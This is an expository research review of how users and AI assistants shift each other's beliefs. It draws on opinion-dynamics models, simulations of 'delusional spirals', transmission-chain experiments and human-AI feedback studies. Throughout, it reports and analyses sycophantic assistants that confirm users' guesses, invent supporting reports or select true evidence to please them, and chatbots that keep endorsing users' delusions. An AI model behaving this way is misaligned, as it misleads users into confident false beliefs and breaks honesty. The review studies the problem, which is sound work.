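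An assistant may also keep an answer because it can see that the answer was its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model answered a question, got advice from a second model and answered again. When it could see its first answer and the advice was neutral, it never changed its answer. When its first answer was hidden and the advice opposed it, the model mostly kept its answer if its initial confidence was above a certain level and mostly switched if it was below. No single value of w describes this learner, because a small difference in confidence around that level can change whether it keeps its answer.

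Models also differ from one another. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares eight models' judgements about whether an argument would change a belief with labels from real attempts at persuasion. Some models were too resistant and others too receptive, so the same user could be harder to persuade than one assistant but easier to persuade than another.

### What makes a user hard to move

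On the user's side, the Australians held firm because they knew the subject, and the jurors who ignored the notepad did so because they gave the last vote no weight. A user who knows little about a topic and thinks highly of the assistant lacks both of these protections.

In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, two people whose estimates were ten points apart still differed by at least seven points, on average, after the same four-word recommendation, which corresponds to a w of about 0.7. Participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their forecast. They moved 41% of the way toward a personal AI's forecast and 44% toward a human expert's, so their w was a little under 0.6. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems together, they gave their own initial forecast only 35% of the weight.

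Suppose the user from the flu shot example, who starts at 40 on a scale where the assistant's default view is 90, gives 59% of the weight to her own view. If the assistant's accommodation is one tenth, alternating turns settle with her at 59 and the replies at 87. If its accommodation is nine tenths, they settle at 43 and 48. She is equally open to persuasion in both cases, but the second assistant's replies are so close to her own view that they barely move her. Both results assume she is a new learner who starts at 40 before each reply, but a real user doesn't start over each time.

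Message length matters too, because n can differ by direction. If her prior and the assistant's each carry as much weight as ten observations, and each side passes on ten at a time, she settles at 57 and the replies at 73. But a typical reply is several paragraphs long, while a typical question is one line. If she reads twenty observations for every two she sends, she settles at 71 and the replies at 87, with the same priors. This probably overstates the effect, since the observations in one reply often repeat each other. The advantage would also shift toward her if the assistant reread a long history of her opinions before every answer.

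The assistant also has an advantage across many users because it brings the same default view to every conversation, while users' priors lean in different directions and partly cancel out, as the balanced extremists' did in the simulation. Users could still change the default view through retraining if enough of those with firm priors leaned the same way. The 5% in the simulation shifted a majority that had almost no prior of its own, but a model trained on thousands of pages about a subject like the flu shot may be much harder to shift.

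## Theory: one user who keeps returning to one assistant

When a user keeps returning to an assistant without memory, her changes of view accumulate, while the assistant starts from the same default each time. In the earlier flu shot example, the user starts at 40 and gives 59% of the weight to her own view, and the assistant has a default of 90 and an accommodation of one tenth. She settled at 59 when she went back to 40 before every reply. If she instead keeps the view she held after the previous reply, still giving her own view 59% of the weight, she moves to 58 after the first reply, 70 after the second and 77 after the third, and eventually settles at 90.

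### A linear model

A simple model makes this more general. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Call the assistant's default view M, the user's current view u, the accommodation c and the susceptibility a. Each reply is then

r = (1 − c)M + cu

and the user moves a share a of the way from u to r. Since r lies only 1 − c of the way from u to M, every exchange multiplies the gap between her view and the default by

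1 − a(1 − c)

If c is below 1, the gap shrinks toward zero and she ends up at the assistant's default view. If c is exactly 1, the replies repeat her own view and it stays where it is. If c is above 1, the replies go further than her own view and the gap grows. As long as a is above zero, its size affects only how fast this happens.

With a susceptibility of 0.1, the gap halves in about 7 exchanges if the assistant doesn't accommodate the user at all, and in about 34 if c is 0.8. If c is 1.2, the gap doubles in 35 exchanges. On the flu shot scale, when the user is at 40, an assistant with a c of 1.2 replies at 30, and she moves to 39. By about the twentieth exchange she is at 16 and the replies have reached 0, the bottom of the scale, and she keeps moving toward it.

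A single reply can therefore be misleading about where the loop will end. At a c of 0.8, the assistant appears to give in to a user at 40 by replying at 50, but she still ends up at 90 because each reply is slightly on the assistant's side of her. A record of her views alone doesn't show whether the assistant is sycophantic or she is stubborn. She would follow exactly the same path if the assistant never accommodated her and her susceptibility were 0.02, so a researcher also has to look at the replies.

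The model also implies that a moderately sycophantic assistant can bring people closer together. Suppose the default is 50 and two users start at 20 and 80. With a c of 0.8, they reach 35 and 65 after 34 exchanges. They would get there in 7 with an assistant that didn't accommodate them, and would stay 60 points apart without an assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment. A moderately sycophantic assistant made people's choices less polarised, although sycophancy itself pushed toward polarisation. The researchers suspect that the replies also contained useful information or raised points that people had overlooked. Only 6 of the 249 experts they surveyed had predicted both effects.

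Sociologists have used models of this type for decades. *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) describes a group whose members repeatedly average their opinions with each other's, while the circumstances that formed their first opinions continue to affect them. If the group is two people and only one of them listens, the listener's opinion ends up a fixed proportion of the way toward the other's. An assistant that starts afresh each time and never accommodates the user corresponds to the person who doesn't listen.

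*Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a paper that Friedkin co-wrote for the claim that no other model of opinion change has been tested in a consistent series of experiments on people. That is some support for the averaging, but not for the case where c is above 1. The standard version keeps every weight between 0 and 1, whereas an assistant that overshoots the user effectively puts a negative weight on its own default.

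### A pull back to the original view

Many of the causes of a user's original view remain after she closes the chat. She may have a sister who distrusts vaccines, or sit next to the colleague who spent three days in bed. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) gives this sort of explanation for the part of Friedkin and Johnsen's model that keeps people near their first opinions.

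Suppose that after each exchange the user slips back a share g of the way to her original view. The gap then settles at

g / (1 − (1 − g)(1 − a(1 − c)))

of its original size. With a at 0.1 and g at 0.05, this is 34% if c is 0, 72% if c is 0.8, and 161% if c is 1.2. The user who started at 40 settles at 73, 54 and 9 respectively. (The last figure would be 14 if the replies can't go below 0.)

Accommodation now affects where she ends up as well as how fast she gets there. Without the pull, an assistant with a c of 0.8 would have brought her to 90, but with it she moves only 14 points. The pull also stops the runaway at a c of 1.2, but with these numbers the gap still grows without limit once c is above about 1.53.

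The pull matters even more if the replies have a small error of their own. Suppose every reply is 2 points lower than the formula gives, perhaps because the assistant dwells on side effects. Without a pull, the user ends up 2 / (1 − c) points below the default. This gap is 2 points if c is 0 and 10 points if c is 0.8, because the assistant keeps adopting the error she picked up from it. If c is 1, she drops a fifth of a point per exchange for as long as she keeps asking. With the pull and a c of 0.8, the same error moves her by less than 3 points.

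*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found something similar in simulated populations of language models. All the models distorted beliefs passed between them as text, but in different ways. For example, GPT models exaggerated beliefs in both directions, while Llama shifted them all downward. When the simulated agents had no attachment to their first opinions, lopsided distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Attachment to those opinions offset most of the error.

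Suppose an assistant with memory carries over its default view for this user, which moves 2% of the way toward her view at each exchange, and she has no pull of her own. With a c of 0.8, her view also moves 2% of the way toward the default, so they meet in the middle at 65. With a c of 0, her view moves five times as fast as the assistant's, so they meet at 82.

### Evidence made to fit the user's guess

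The linear model describes what the user thinks but not how sure she is. Batista and Griffiths prove a result about confidence. They consider a user who reasons by Bayes' rule and an assistant that produces evidence to fit whatever she has just suggested:

1. The user picks a hypothesis h* at random, in proportion to how strongly she believes it, and tells the assistant.
2. The assistant gives her a piece of evidence d of the kind she would expect to see if h* were true. It does so with probability P(d | h*).
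3. She assumes that d came from the world and updates on it.

If P(h) is her probability for some hypothesis h before the exchange, then her probability afterwards, averaged over everything she might suggest and everything the assistant might reply, is

Σ_d [P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)] × [Σ_h* P(d | h*) P(h*)]

The second bracket equals P(d), so it cancels the P(d) in the first. This leaves Σ_d P(d | h) P(h), which is P(h) again. The same cancellation keeps a chain of samplers at its prior.

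For example, the user who starts at 20% for "dangerous" suggests it 20% of the time and "safe" 80% of the time, so she gets a worrying report with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 44%. A worrying report raises her belief to 27.3%, as before, and a reassuring one lowers it to 14.3%. Her average belief after the report is 0.44 × 27.3% + 0.56 × 14.3% = 20%.

As the reports accumulate, however, each individual user moves away from 20% and becomes increasingly certain of one hypothesis or the other. In the long run, 20% of such users become sure that the vaccine is dangerous and 80% become sure that it is safe, so the average belief is still 20%. Batista and Griffiths make this argument for a user who sticks with the hypothesis she first picked. It also holds if she picks again before every reply, because the reports then arrive with exactly the frequencies she expects. For the same reason,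 she cannot tell from the reports that anything is wrong.

An assistant that ignored her suggestions and passed on reports from the world would lead all these users to the truth. If the vaccine is safe, a hundred reports contain on average 20 more reassuring ones than worrying ones, which divides her odds of "dangerous" by more than 3,000. With the obliging assistant, whether the vaccine is safe has no effect on the outcome. Batista and Griffiths's experiment with the number puzzle supports the prediction that people become more confident without getting closer to the answer.

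The average stays the same only if the assistant produces evidence in the proportions that the user's hypothesis implies, including some evidence against it. An assistant that confirms her suggestion every time exaggerates whichever view she already favours. If she starts at 20%, one exchange lowers the average to 17%, and in the long run only about 1% of such users become sure that the vaccine is dangerous. If she starts at 80%, about 99% do. This resembles the difference between samplers and maximisers in a chain. An always-agreeable assistant is most dangerous to people who already lean toward a mistake, but it also makes people who lean toward the truth more confident without good reason.

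### A hundred rounds with a sycophantic chatbot

Chandra and colleagues simulated an assistant that is sycophantic only some of the time. In their simulations the vaccine is safe, and the user starts out 50% confident that it is. Each round follows the same four steps as before: she voices an opinion, the assistant draws reports, it chooses a reply, and she updates her belief.

The chatbot draws two reports each time, and each has a 40% chance of being worrying. With probability π, the *rate of sycophancy*, it gives whichever reply most raises her confidence in what she just said, making up a report if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two reports at random and passes it on truthfully. A naive user assumes it always picks at random.

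The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven rates of sycophancy, from 0 to 1. They counted how many conversations had a "catastrophic delusional spiral", meaning that the user became at least 99% sure, at any point, that the vaccine was dangerous. They chose 99% because someone that sure might cancel a vaccination appointment.

If each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, a naive user's odds rise by a factor of about 130 once worrying reports exceed reassuring ones by twelve, which takes her from 50% to just over 99%. With an impartial chatbot this can happen only through bad luck, and the chance is at most (0.4 / 0.6)¹², or 0.8%. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, half the users become sure of the falsehood and half of the truth. This chatbot's reply to a user's first remark takes her to 60% on the side she voiced, and under the model's rules about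 three quarters of users end up certain of whatever they said first.

The sycophantic chatbot produced significantly more spirals than the impartial one at every rate of sycophancy the researchers tried, even 10%. To check that the cause was agreement and not just false information, they also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, whatever the user had said. It produced fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every rate. If it makes up every report, the reports are equivalent to coin tosses, and about 23% of users will at some point in 100 rounds have seen twelve more reports on the worrying side than on the other, compared with 50% of users with the sycophantic chatbot.

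The count includes users who reach 99% and later come back down. Whether they come back depends on π. A user who is nearly certain of danger says so almost every time, so she gets a worrying report with probability π + 0.4(1 − π). This exceeds one half only when π is above 17%, and the false belief then sustains itself. At 10%, reassuring reports outnumber worrying ones, so she would eventually recover, though it could take more than 100 rounds.

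It is hard to know which side of that line real assistants are on. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a rough guide, from tests that Fanous and colleagues ran on leading models in 2025. Batista and Griffiths cite the same tests as showing sycophancy in 58% of cases, but a switch from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 15%. The 58% rate is far above the 17% line and the 15% rate is just below it, but neither measures exactly what π stands for. The tested models are also at least a year old.

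### A chatbot that tells only the truth

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a chatbot that never makes anything up. When it is sycophantic, it picks whichever of the two true reports better supports what the user said. Spirals became less common, but even at a sycophancy rate of 10% they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

True reports can sustain a false belief. If the user says "dangerous", an always-sycophantic chatbot passes on a worrying report whenever at least one of the two is worrying, which happens 64% of the time. If she says "safe", she gets a worrying report only when both are worrying, which happens 16% of the time. When she is 71% sure of danger, she hears equal numbers of worrying and reassuring reports. Above 71%, she hears more worrying ones and tends to become surer, while below it she tends to return to the truth. A user who starts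 at 50% therefore needs some bad luck before the chatbot's selections start to make her surer of danger, but she needs none if the chatbot makes things up.

The false belief can sustain itself only if the truthful chatbot is sycophantic more than about 42% of the time, compared with 17% for the one that fabricates. But this advantage depends on the chatbot having only two reports to choose from, a number the researchers picked for convenience. With ten reports, at least one would be worrying 99% of the time, and the truthful chatbot would be almost as dangerous as the fabricating one. A real assistant that can search the web for vaccine side effects has far more than ten. So the simulations probably overstate how much accuracy protects users on subjects with a large literature.

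### A user who has been warned

The other simulated remedy is a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She first treats every rate of sycophancy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each reply she revises her estimate of the rate together with her belief about the vaccine. If the reports keep matching what she has just said, she starts to discount them.

This made spirals much rarer. PPC Land notes that the researchers' plots of spirals go up to 1.5% for these users and 60% for naive ones. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50%. They became rarer from about 60% upward, because the user could quickly tell that the chatbot was flattering her. With a very sycophantic chatbot, her belief about the vaccine stayed near 50%, so she avoided the false belief but learned almost nothing.

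When the forewarned user talked to the truthful chatbot, spirals were significantly more common than the baseline at sycophancy rates of 20% and above. The truthful sycophant was more dangerous to her than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones. She also had trouble with a chatbot that made up reports at random at least 80% of the time, because its inventions didn't match her remarks and so gave her little to detect.

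The researchers conclude that even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, but the two kinds of user support this to different degrees. The naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly to a false assumption about where her evidence comes from, so her errors aren't surprising. The forewarned user's assumptions allow for the chatbot's behaviour, which mathematically limits how often someone like her can be badly wrong. If she starts at 50%, the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considers possible. Her risk can exceed that limit at some rates only if it is below the limit at others. Anyone who acts whenever she is 99% sure should expect to be wrong about 1 time in 100 anyway.

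Real users are unlikely to do as well after a warning as the simulated user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot would choose its replies and keeps track of two unknowns at once for a hundred rounds. Chandra and colleagues point out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. This is a good reason to care about small effects, but the simulated rates can't predict how many people will be affected, because they depend on the starting belief and the 99% threshold. The comparisons between chatbots are more reliable, because the researchers report that these patterns stayed the same when they changed the settings.

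### More than two answers

With only two hypotheses, every report against one is a report for the other, and the user can become extreme only by becoming certain. She can't decide that the shot is safe but not worth having, or move from a doubt about this year's vaccine to a theory about all vaccines. The linear model does allow intermediate and more extreme positions, but it has no measure of confidence. Batista and Griffiths's proof works for any number of hypotheses, but the user must have all of them in mind from the start. None of the three describes a conversation in which the assistant suggests an idea the user had never considered.

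The rate of sycophancy is also fixed for the whole conversation. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) summarises an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic when the user is satisfied, and this speeds up the spiral. In the linear model, c would then rise over time, and a user who was moving toward the default view could start moving away from it.

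### Evidence and friends outside the chat

In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the user learns about the vaccine only from the chatbot. Suppose she also reads one randomly chosen report elsewhere in every round, and the chatbot always confirms what she says, inventing reports when necessary. She tends to move toward the truth as long as she is less than 60% sure the vaccine is dangerous. Above 60%, the chatbot's replies outweigh the outside reports. If she is nearly certain, she would need more than five outside reports per reply to move back toward the truth. With a truthful chatbot that chooses between two reports, she would need only one or two per reply. Outside evidence is much more effective before she has made up her mind, so someone who checks a claim only after a long conversation may need a lot of it.

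Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the user's confidence changes continuously and tends to return to its usual level when she is left alone. The strength of the feedback is the product of how much the assistant echoes her and how much she enjoys flattery. If she has no leaning of her own, feedback below a certain threshold dies out and she returns to 50%. Above the threshold, a slight tilt away from 50% in either direction grows. At twice the threshold, in their equation she settles at about 90% or 10%. Strong enough outside evidence can push her from one side to the other, but if a truthful assistant selects the evidence to suit her, it adds to the feedback.

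Friends don't necessarily correct a user's false belief. *Teacher Knows It Best*, by the same researchers, puts these users in a network where each person also moves toward her neighbours' views. When everyone had the same kind of assistant and the same tilt toward the false belief, the whole network stayed stuck in it. A small number of well-connected people who moved steadily toward the truth, whatever their neighbours thought, eventually brought the others with them. These results come from equations and simulations, and the researchers haven't tested them on people. They suggest that friends help when their information comes from a different source.

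### Forgetting

The linear model keeps the user's susceptibility constant, but a Bayesian user who forgets nothing becomes harder to move with every reply. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the share of the gap she closes equals the weight of the new evidence divided by the weight of everything she has taken in so far, including her prior. If her prior is worth nine observations and each reply counts as one, she closes a tenth of the gap after the first reply and a twentieth after the eleventh. With an assistant that doesn't accommodate her, the gap then halves in 9 exchanges instead of 7. At a c of 0.8, halving takes about 290 exchanges instead of 34, and at a c of 1.2, doubling takes about 300 instead of 35. Her beliefs still move toward the same long-run outcome as in the linear model, but she may never have enough conversations to reach it.

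If old evidence fades, she stays open to new replies, so a persistent assistant can keep moving her. Her original view also regains some of its influence, which brings her part of the way back between conversations. The paper shows that a Bayesian who forgets in this way follows Friedkin and Johnsen's rule at each step, including its pull toward the original view.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly a message's influence fades, using about 390,000 messages from 19 people who had developed delusional beliefs while using chatbots. It measures how much a message endorsing a delusion raised the chance of another one later. The effect of a chatbot's message on the user fell by half within one user message, and the effect of a user's message on the chatbot faded even faster. Each party's effect on its own later messages lasted longer, with a half-life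 of about two and a half messages. These figures describe what people wrote, and the effects on what they believed may last longer. All 19 cases were also severe.

The same records also count against the assumption that the assistant starts from its default each time. Over a conversation, the chatbot's cumulative influence on its own later messages was the strongest of the four influences. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to keep endorsing it, even without further encouragement from the user. The default view M in the linear model therefore describes the assistant at the start of a new chat, but in a conversation that lasts for weeks, the assistant's earlier replies also influence what it says.

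## Transmission-chain experiments with people, models and mixtures of both

A chain of learners who share a prior should end at that prior, whatever the first learner heard. Psychologists have used this result to infer what people expect, by running a chain and looking at where it settles.

In an early experiment of this kind, 288 students in chains of nine learned how the height of one bar on a screen depended on the width of another. Some chains began with a rising line, others with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Of the 32 chains, 28 ended on the rising line that people tend to expect, three ended on a falling line, and one never settled.

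In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) applied the method to everyday quantities, building each chain from one person's answers. They asked 35 people questions such as how long a 39-year-old man would live. If someone answered 78, the computer picked a random age below 78, say 22, and later asked the same person about a man of that age, with questions about film takings, poems and pharaohs' reigns in between. By the fourth question at the latest, the answers no longer depended on where the chain had started. Over the last ten questions, the answers were distributed much as they would have been if people had known the real distributions and answered by sampling. The match was very close for life spans, film takings and reigns, and looser for film lengths and baking times.

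Here the researchers could compare the chain's endpoint with actual life spans and box-office figures, but no such check exists for a prior about a tax policy.

Chains of people don't always revert to what everyone already expected. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which chains of eight people played an unfamiliar video game. Each player could die only twice, and then wrote advice for the next player. The chains improved about as fast as single players with unlimited lives. Each player got some evidence from the game itself, and a written message can hold far more than the single remark that the bus passengers in the theory passed on.

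### Whether models sample or maximise

The convergence theorem assumes that learners sample from their posterior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, tested whether language models do this, using a coin task with which Zhu and Griffiths had tried to read out models' priors in 2024. Each round has three steps:

1. The model sees how many of 10 coin tosses came up heads, and predicts the number of heads in 100 tosses.
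2. A computer takes the prediction as the coin's bias, so a prediction of 30 means a coin that lands heads 30% of the time.
3. The computer tosses that coin 10 times and gives the model the new count.

Zhu and Griffiths's chains clustered at the two extremes, as if the model had a prior that every coin lands always heads or always tails. Cui and Yu point out that a model with no prior expectations could produce the same result. Suppose the model just scales up what it sees, so that 3 heads in 10 become 30 in 100. The count then changes by chance until it reaches 0 or 10, and it stays there, because a model that has seen 10 heads in 10 predicts 100 in 100. The average count across chains stays the same, so a chain that begins with 3 heads has a 30% chance of ending at all heads and a 70% chance of ending at all tails. It would be a mistake to infer the model's prior from these results, because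 they depend on the starting count.

Such a model is the unbiased maximiser from the theory, which reproduces the share it was given. The same arithmetic applies to Batista and Griffiths's obliging assistant, whose users individually become certain while their average belief does not change.

The starting point affects where a chain ends up for this kind of maximiser but not for a sampler, so Cui and Yu started chains from different counts between 0 and 10. GPT-4o mini's endpoints depended on the starting count, in exactly the proportions given above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every start, centred on a fair coin for the two Claude models and leaning toward tails for Llama. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads. It avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave that extreme but not all heads. Gemma 2 2B showed the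 reverse pattern.

On a life-expectancy question like the one above, all the models reached the same distribution whatever the starting age. Cui and Yu take this as a sign of sampling, but it is weaker evidence of sampling than the coin result. The computer draws a new random age in each round, so a model that always answered 80 for anyone under 75 could also reach a distribution that didn't depend on the starting age. The test can rule out sampling, but a model that passes may still be a maximiser with a prior.

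The answer seems to depend on both the model and the question. All six models are from 2024, so their successors may not split the same way. But a chain that runs through a model may end at an exaggerated version of the model's prior, or at an extreme that depends on the first input, rather than at the prior itself.

### A hundred retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 separate calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran every chain 100 times.

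One text was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, with 26 marked facts, quotations and qualifications. On average, about nine of these survived, in a text of about 50 words, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but half of the hedges, quotations and percentages were gone within three steps. Some of this loss comes simply from following the instruction to include only the important parts.

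The chains also pulled the level of confidence toward a common value. Ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, started with scores from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten were close to 4.4, though the versions that started out more assertive still scored very slightly higher. Chains with a shared prior should converge like this once the starting text has almost no influence.

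Emotional intensity dropped too, but less evenly. On a seven-point scale, the rating for a post in capital letters about a new job and a move to another city fell from 6.75 to 3.65. The rating for a calmer but still thrilled version fell from 5.05 to 1.50, ending lower than that of a version that started only moderately excited.

The texts took on the model's tone, but there is little sign that they took on its opinions. A text with three perspectives on data privacy kept fewer than one of them on average, and the chains recast the disagreement as a framework with principles and numbered points. Yet the final versions hardly argued for any position. The researchers also ran chains on texts with four arguments each, about apartment buildings in residential areas and about a controversial speaker at a university. Arguments that people tend to find strong kept 25% of their key content, compared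 with 14% for weak ones. Arguments for and against the proposals kept nearly the same share, 19% and 20%.

However, these texts were initially balanced. A one-sided text that conflicts with the model's default view would be a harder test, and would more closely resemble a conversation with a user who has stated her opinion.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then gave people either the original texts or the versions from the end of the chains. Readers found the retold versions more credible and polished, but they remembered fewer facts from them and found them less balanced. Someone who lets an assistant rewrite her argument a few times may likewise come to think it is better supported than she did when she wrote it, because the rewrites have removed her "probably".

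### Models trained on the output of models

Retraining is a slower kind of chain, in which each new model learns from text that an earlier one wrote. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained two small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, for ten generations. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 passages, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model. Every generation therefore began with the same prior, like each new person in a chain.

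The idea builds on a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues. As Guo and colleagues summarise it, feeding a model its own output strengthens its biases with each generation if the model learns from the examples in its prompt roughly as a Bayesian would. For a sampler, the output moves steadily toward the prior and then stops.

In the new experiment, rare forms disappeared before common ones, at rates that closely matched data from people, and word forms became more regular in English, German and Turkish. The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings shared a structure, for example whether sentences about giving put the giver, the gift and the recipient in the same order. This measure peaked at 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so anyone who stopped after three generations would have concluded that self-training makes a model's language more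 orderly.

The researchers could sustain this consistency by keeping only the 70% of passages that did best on tests of usefulness, such as whether another model could answer questions from them. Keeping a random 70% didn't work. This fits the theoretical result that a chain avoids drifting only if enough outside evidence enters at every step.

It also means the choice of filter matters a great deal. If a developer instead selected training text by users' thumbs-up, the filter would push each generation toward whatever users approve of. Guo and colleagues didn't try such a filter, and both their models are several years old.

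### Models that see one another's choices

In a chain, each learner receives information from one predecessor, whereas a running total combines information from everyone who came before. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 13 models recommend songs. Each population consisted of hundreds of copies of one model, with different personas, acting one after another. Each copy chose four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and recommended any number of the four. In some populations, each copy could see how many recommendations every song had so far.

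The visible counts moved all 13 models' recommendations away from what each model chose without them. When the titles were also sorted by popularity, the first 30 copies' choices predicted the choices of the other 690 better than the songs' independent appeal did. A few early recommendations, made partly by chance, could decide which song won.

On average, the models moved about four times as far from their independent choices as people had in a well-known experiment with a similar design. With counts shown but titles in random order, they moved about nine times as far as people. The comparison is rough, because the people heard different songs and their choices were measured by downloads. With sorted titles, GPT-5 moved about as far as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. More capable models herded less, so an assistant built on a weak model may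 give much more weight to what others have said, and less to its own default, than one built on a strong model.

### From people to an algorithm and on to other people

Chains that include both people and AI are the most directly relevant to the loop between user and assistant. The best-known experiments, with 1,401 participants in all, are in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024).

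The experiment began with a small human bias. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the trials, before participants had got used to the task.

The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on new arrays. It chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The same classifier was 96% accurate when they trained it on the correct answers, so the problem was how it handled the human data.

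To find the cause, they created two further sets of training labels, each with 53% "more sad". The classifier reproduced the 3-point bias exactly when the labels were otherwise correct, but called every array "more sad" when they were otherwise random. If the pictures carry no information about the labels and slightly more than half of the labels are "sad", the best guess is always "sad". A chain of maximisers goes from a 60% prior to full agreement for the same reason. People's judgements of the faces were right only 63% of the time, which put the classifier between these two cases.

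In the last stage, 50 new people first judged 150 arrays alone, and by the end of this practice they had no bias left. For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave an initial answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of 50 arrays and 61% in the last block. They had learned the classifier's bias and were applying it before they saw its answer.

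Glickman and Sharot compared this with a chain made up only of people. In place of the classifier, 50 people studied the first group's answers and then judged ten new arrays each. They chose "more sad" 55% of the time, about as often as the people they had learned from. When another 50 people saw these answers, their own judgements didn't shift.

The difference could come from the answers themselves or from what people think of AI, so the researchers also ran both versions with the wrong label:

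| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Own answers changed after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Classifier | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Whether people changed an answer immediately depended mostly on whether the source was labelled as AI or human. They changed about a third of their answers when they thought an AI disagreed with them, even if the "AI" was really other people. The real source had more effect than the label on the bias that people retained, though the label's effect grew over time. The classifier biased people more than other people did, partly because its answers were more biased and perhaps also because they were less noisy.

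The experiment covers one turn of the loop, since nobody trained a second classifier on the last group's answers. Those people ended at 61%, so a second classifier would probably have been more biased than the first, but the paper's snowball effect is an extrapolation.

### Accurate algorithms teach too

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots moving on a screen were moving to the right. After each estimate, they saw the answer of one of three fixed-rule algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one was correct on average but erratic.

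With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates drifted about 2 points to the right over 30 trials. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The erratic one had no clear effect. Both effects were larger when other participants spent five blocks with a single algorithm. Bias reached 5 points with the biased algorithm, and error fell by 3.6 points with the accurate one. People had to commit to an estimate before they saw the algorithm's answer, so they weren't copying it.

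The biased and accurate algorithms changed people by the same amount relative to the usual variation, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. People who think they learned from good advice and ignored bad advice may therefore have been influenced by the bad advice too.

The third experiment used a real image generator, Stable Diffusion. The researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from line-ups of six people, before and after seeing some of these images, three at a time, for a second and a half. They picked a White man in 32% of line-ups before seeing the images and 38% after. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share went from 28% to 27%.

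These systems were an image classifier, three fixed rules and an image generator, not chat assistants. None of them argued, explained, agreed with people to please them or adapted to the participant. In the linear model's terms, accommodation was zero, and people drifted toward the default view M whether it was right or wrong, as the model predicts. The experiments therefore support the half of the loop in which people learn from a machine, but they don't test an assistant that also moves toward the user. They also don't establish how long the learned bias lasts.

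### Grids of people and models

The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) recommends comparing groups of people, groups of AI systems and mixed groups under otherwise identical conditions. Two experiments have done this on a grid of 25 positions. In each round, a new participant at every position sees the texts written at neighbouring positions in the previous round, picks one and rewrites it for the next round.

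*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) used short stories. Every position in a grid began with the same story, in which a man called John can't find his key because his cat is playing with it behind the door. After 25 rounds, the stories in the human-only grid were still about John, the cat and the key, while those in the GPT-4o-only grid had shifted to dreams, celestial dancing and the cosmos. The stories in the GPT-4o-only grid were the most varied at first, but they grew more alike as the rounds went on.

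The mixed grid combined 254 people with 371 calls to GPT-4o. Its stories began about as similar to one another as the human-only stories, and ended as the most varied of the three grids. Their vocabulary lay between that of the human and AI stories. The researchers suggest that people supplied continuity and the model novelty. Readers didn't find the mixed stories more creative, though, rating them 2.3 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the human-only stories and 3.6 for the AI-only ones.

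In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) studied how opinions on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease spread across a grid. Slightly more of the starting statements were for yes than for no, and the two sides began in separate halves of the grid. For eight rounds, people, the model Grok-4-Fast or an equal mix of both chose the statement their neighbours would most likely agree with and rewrote it. People didn't know which statements came from the model.

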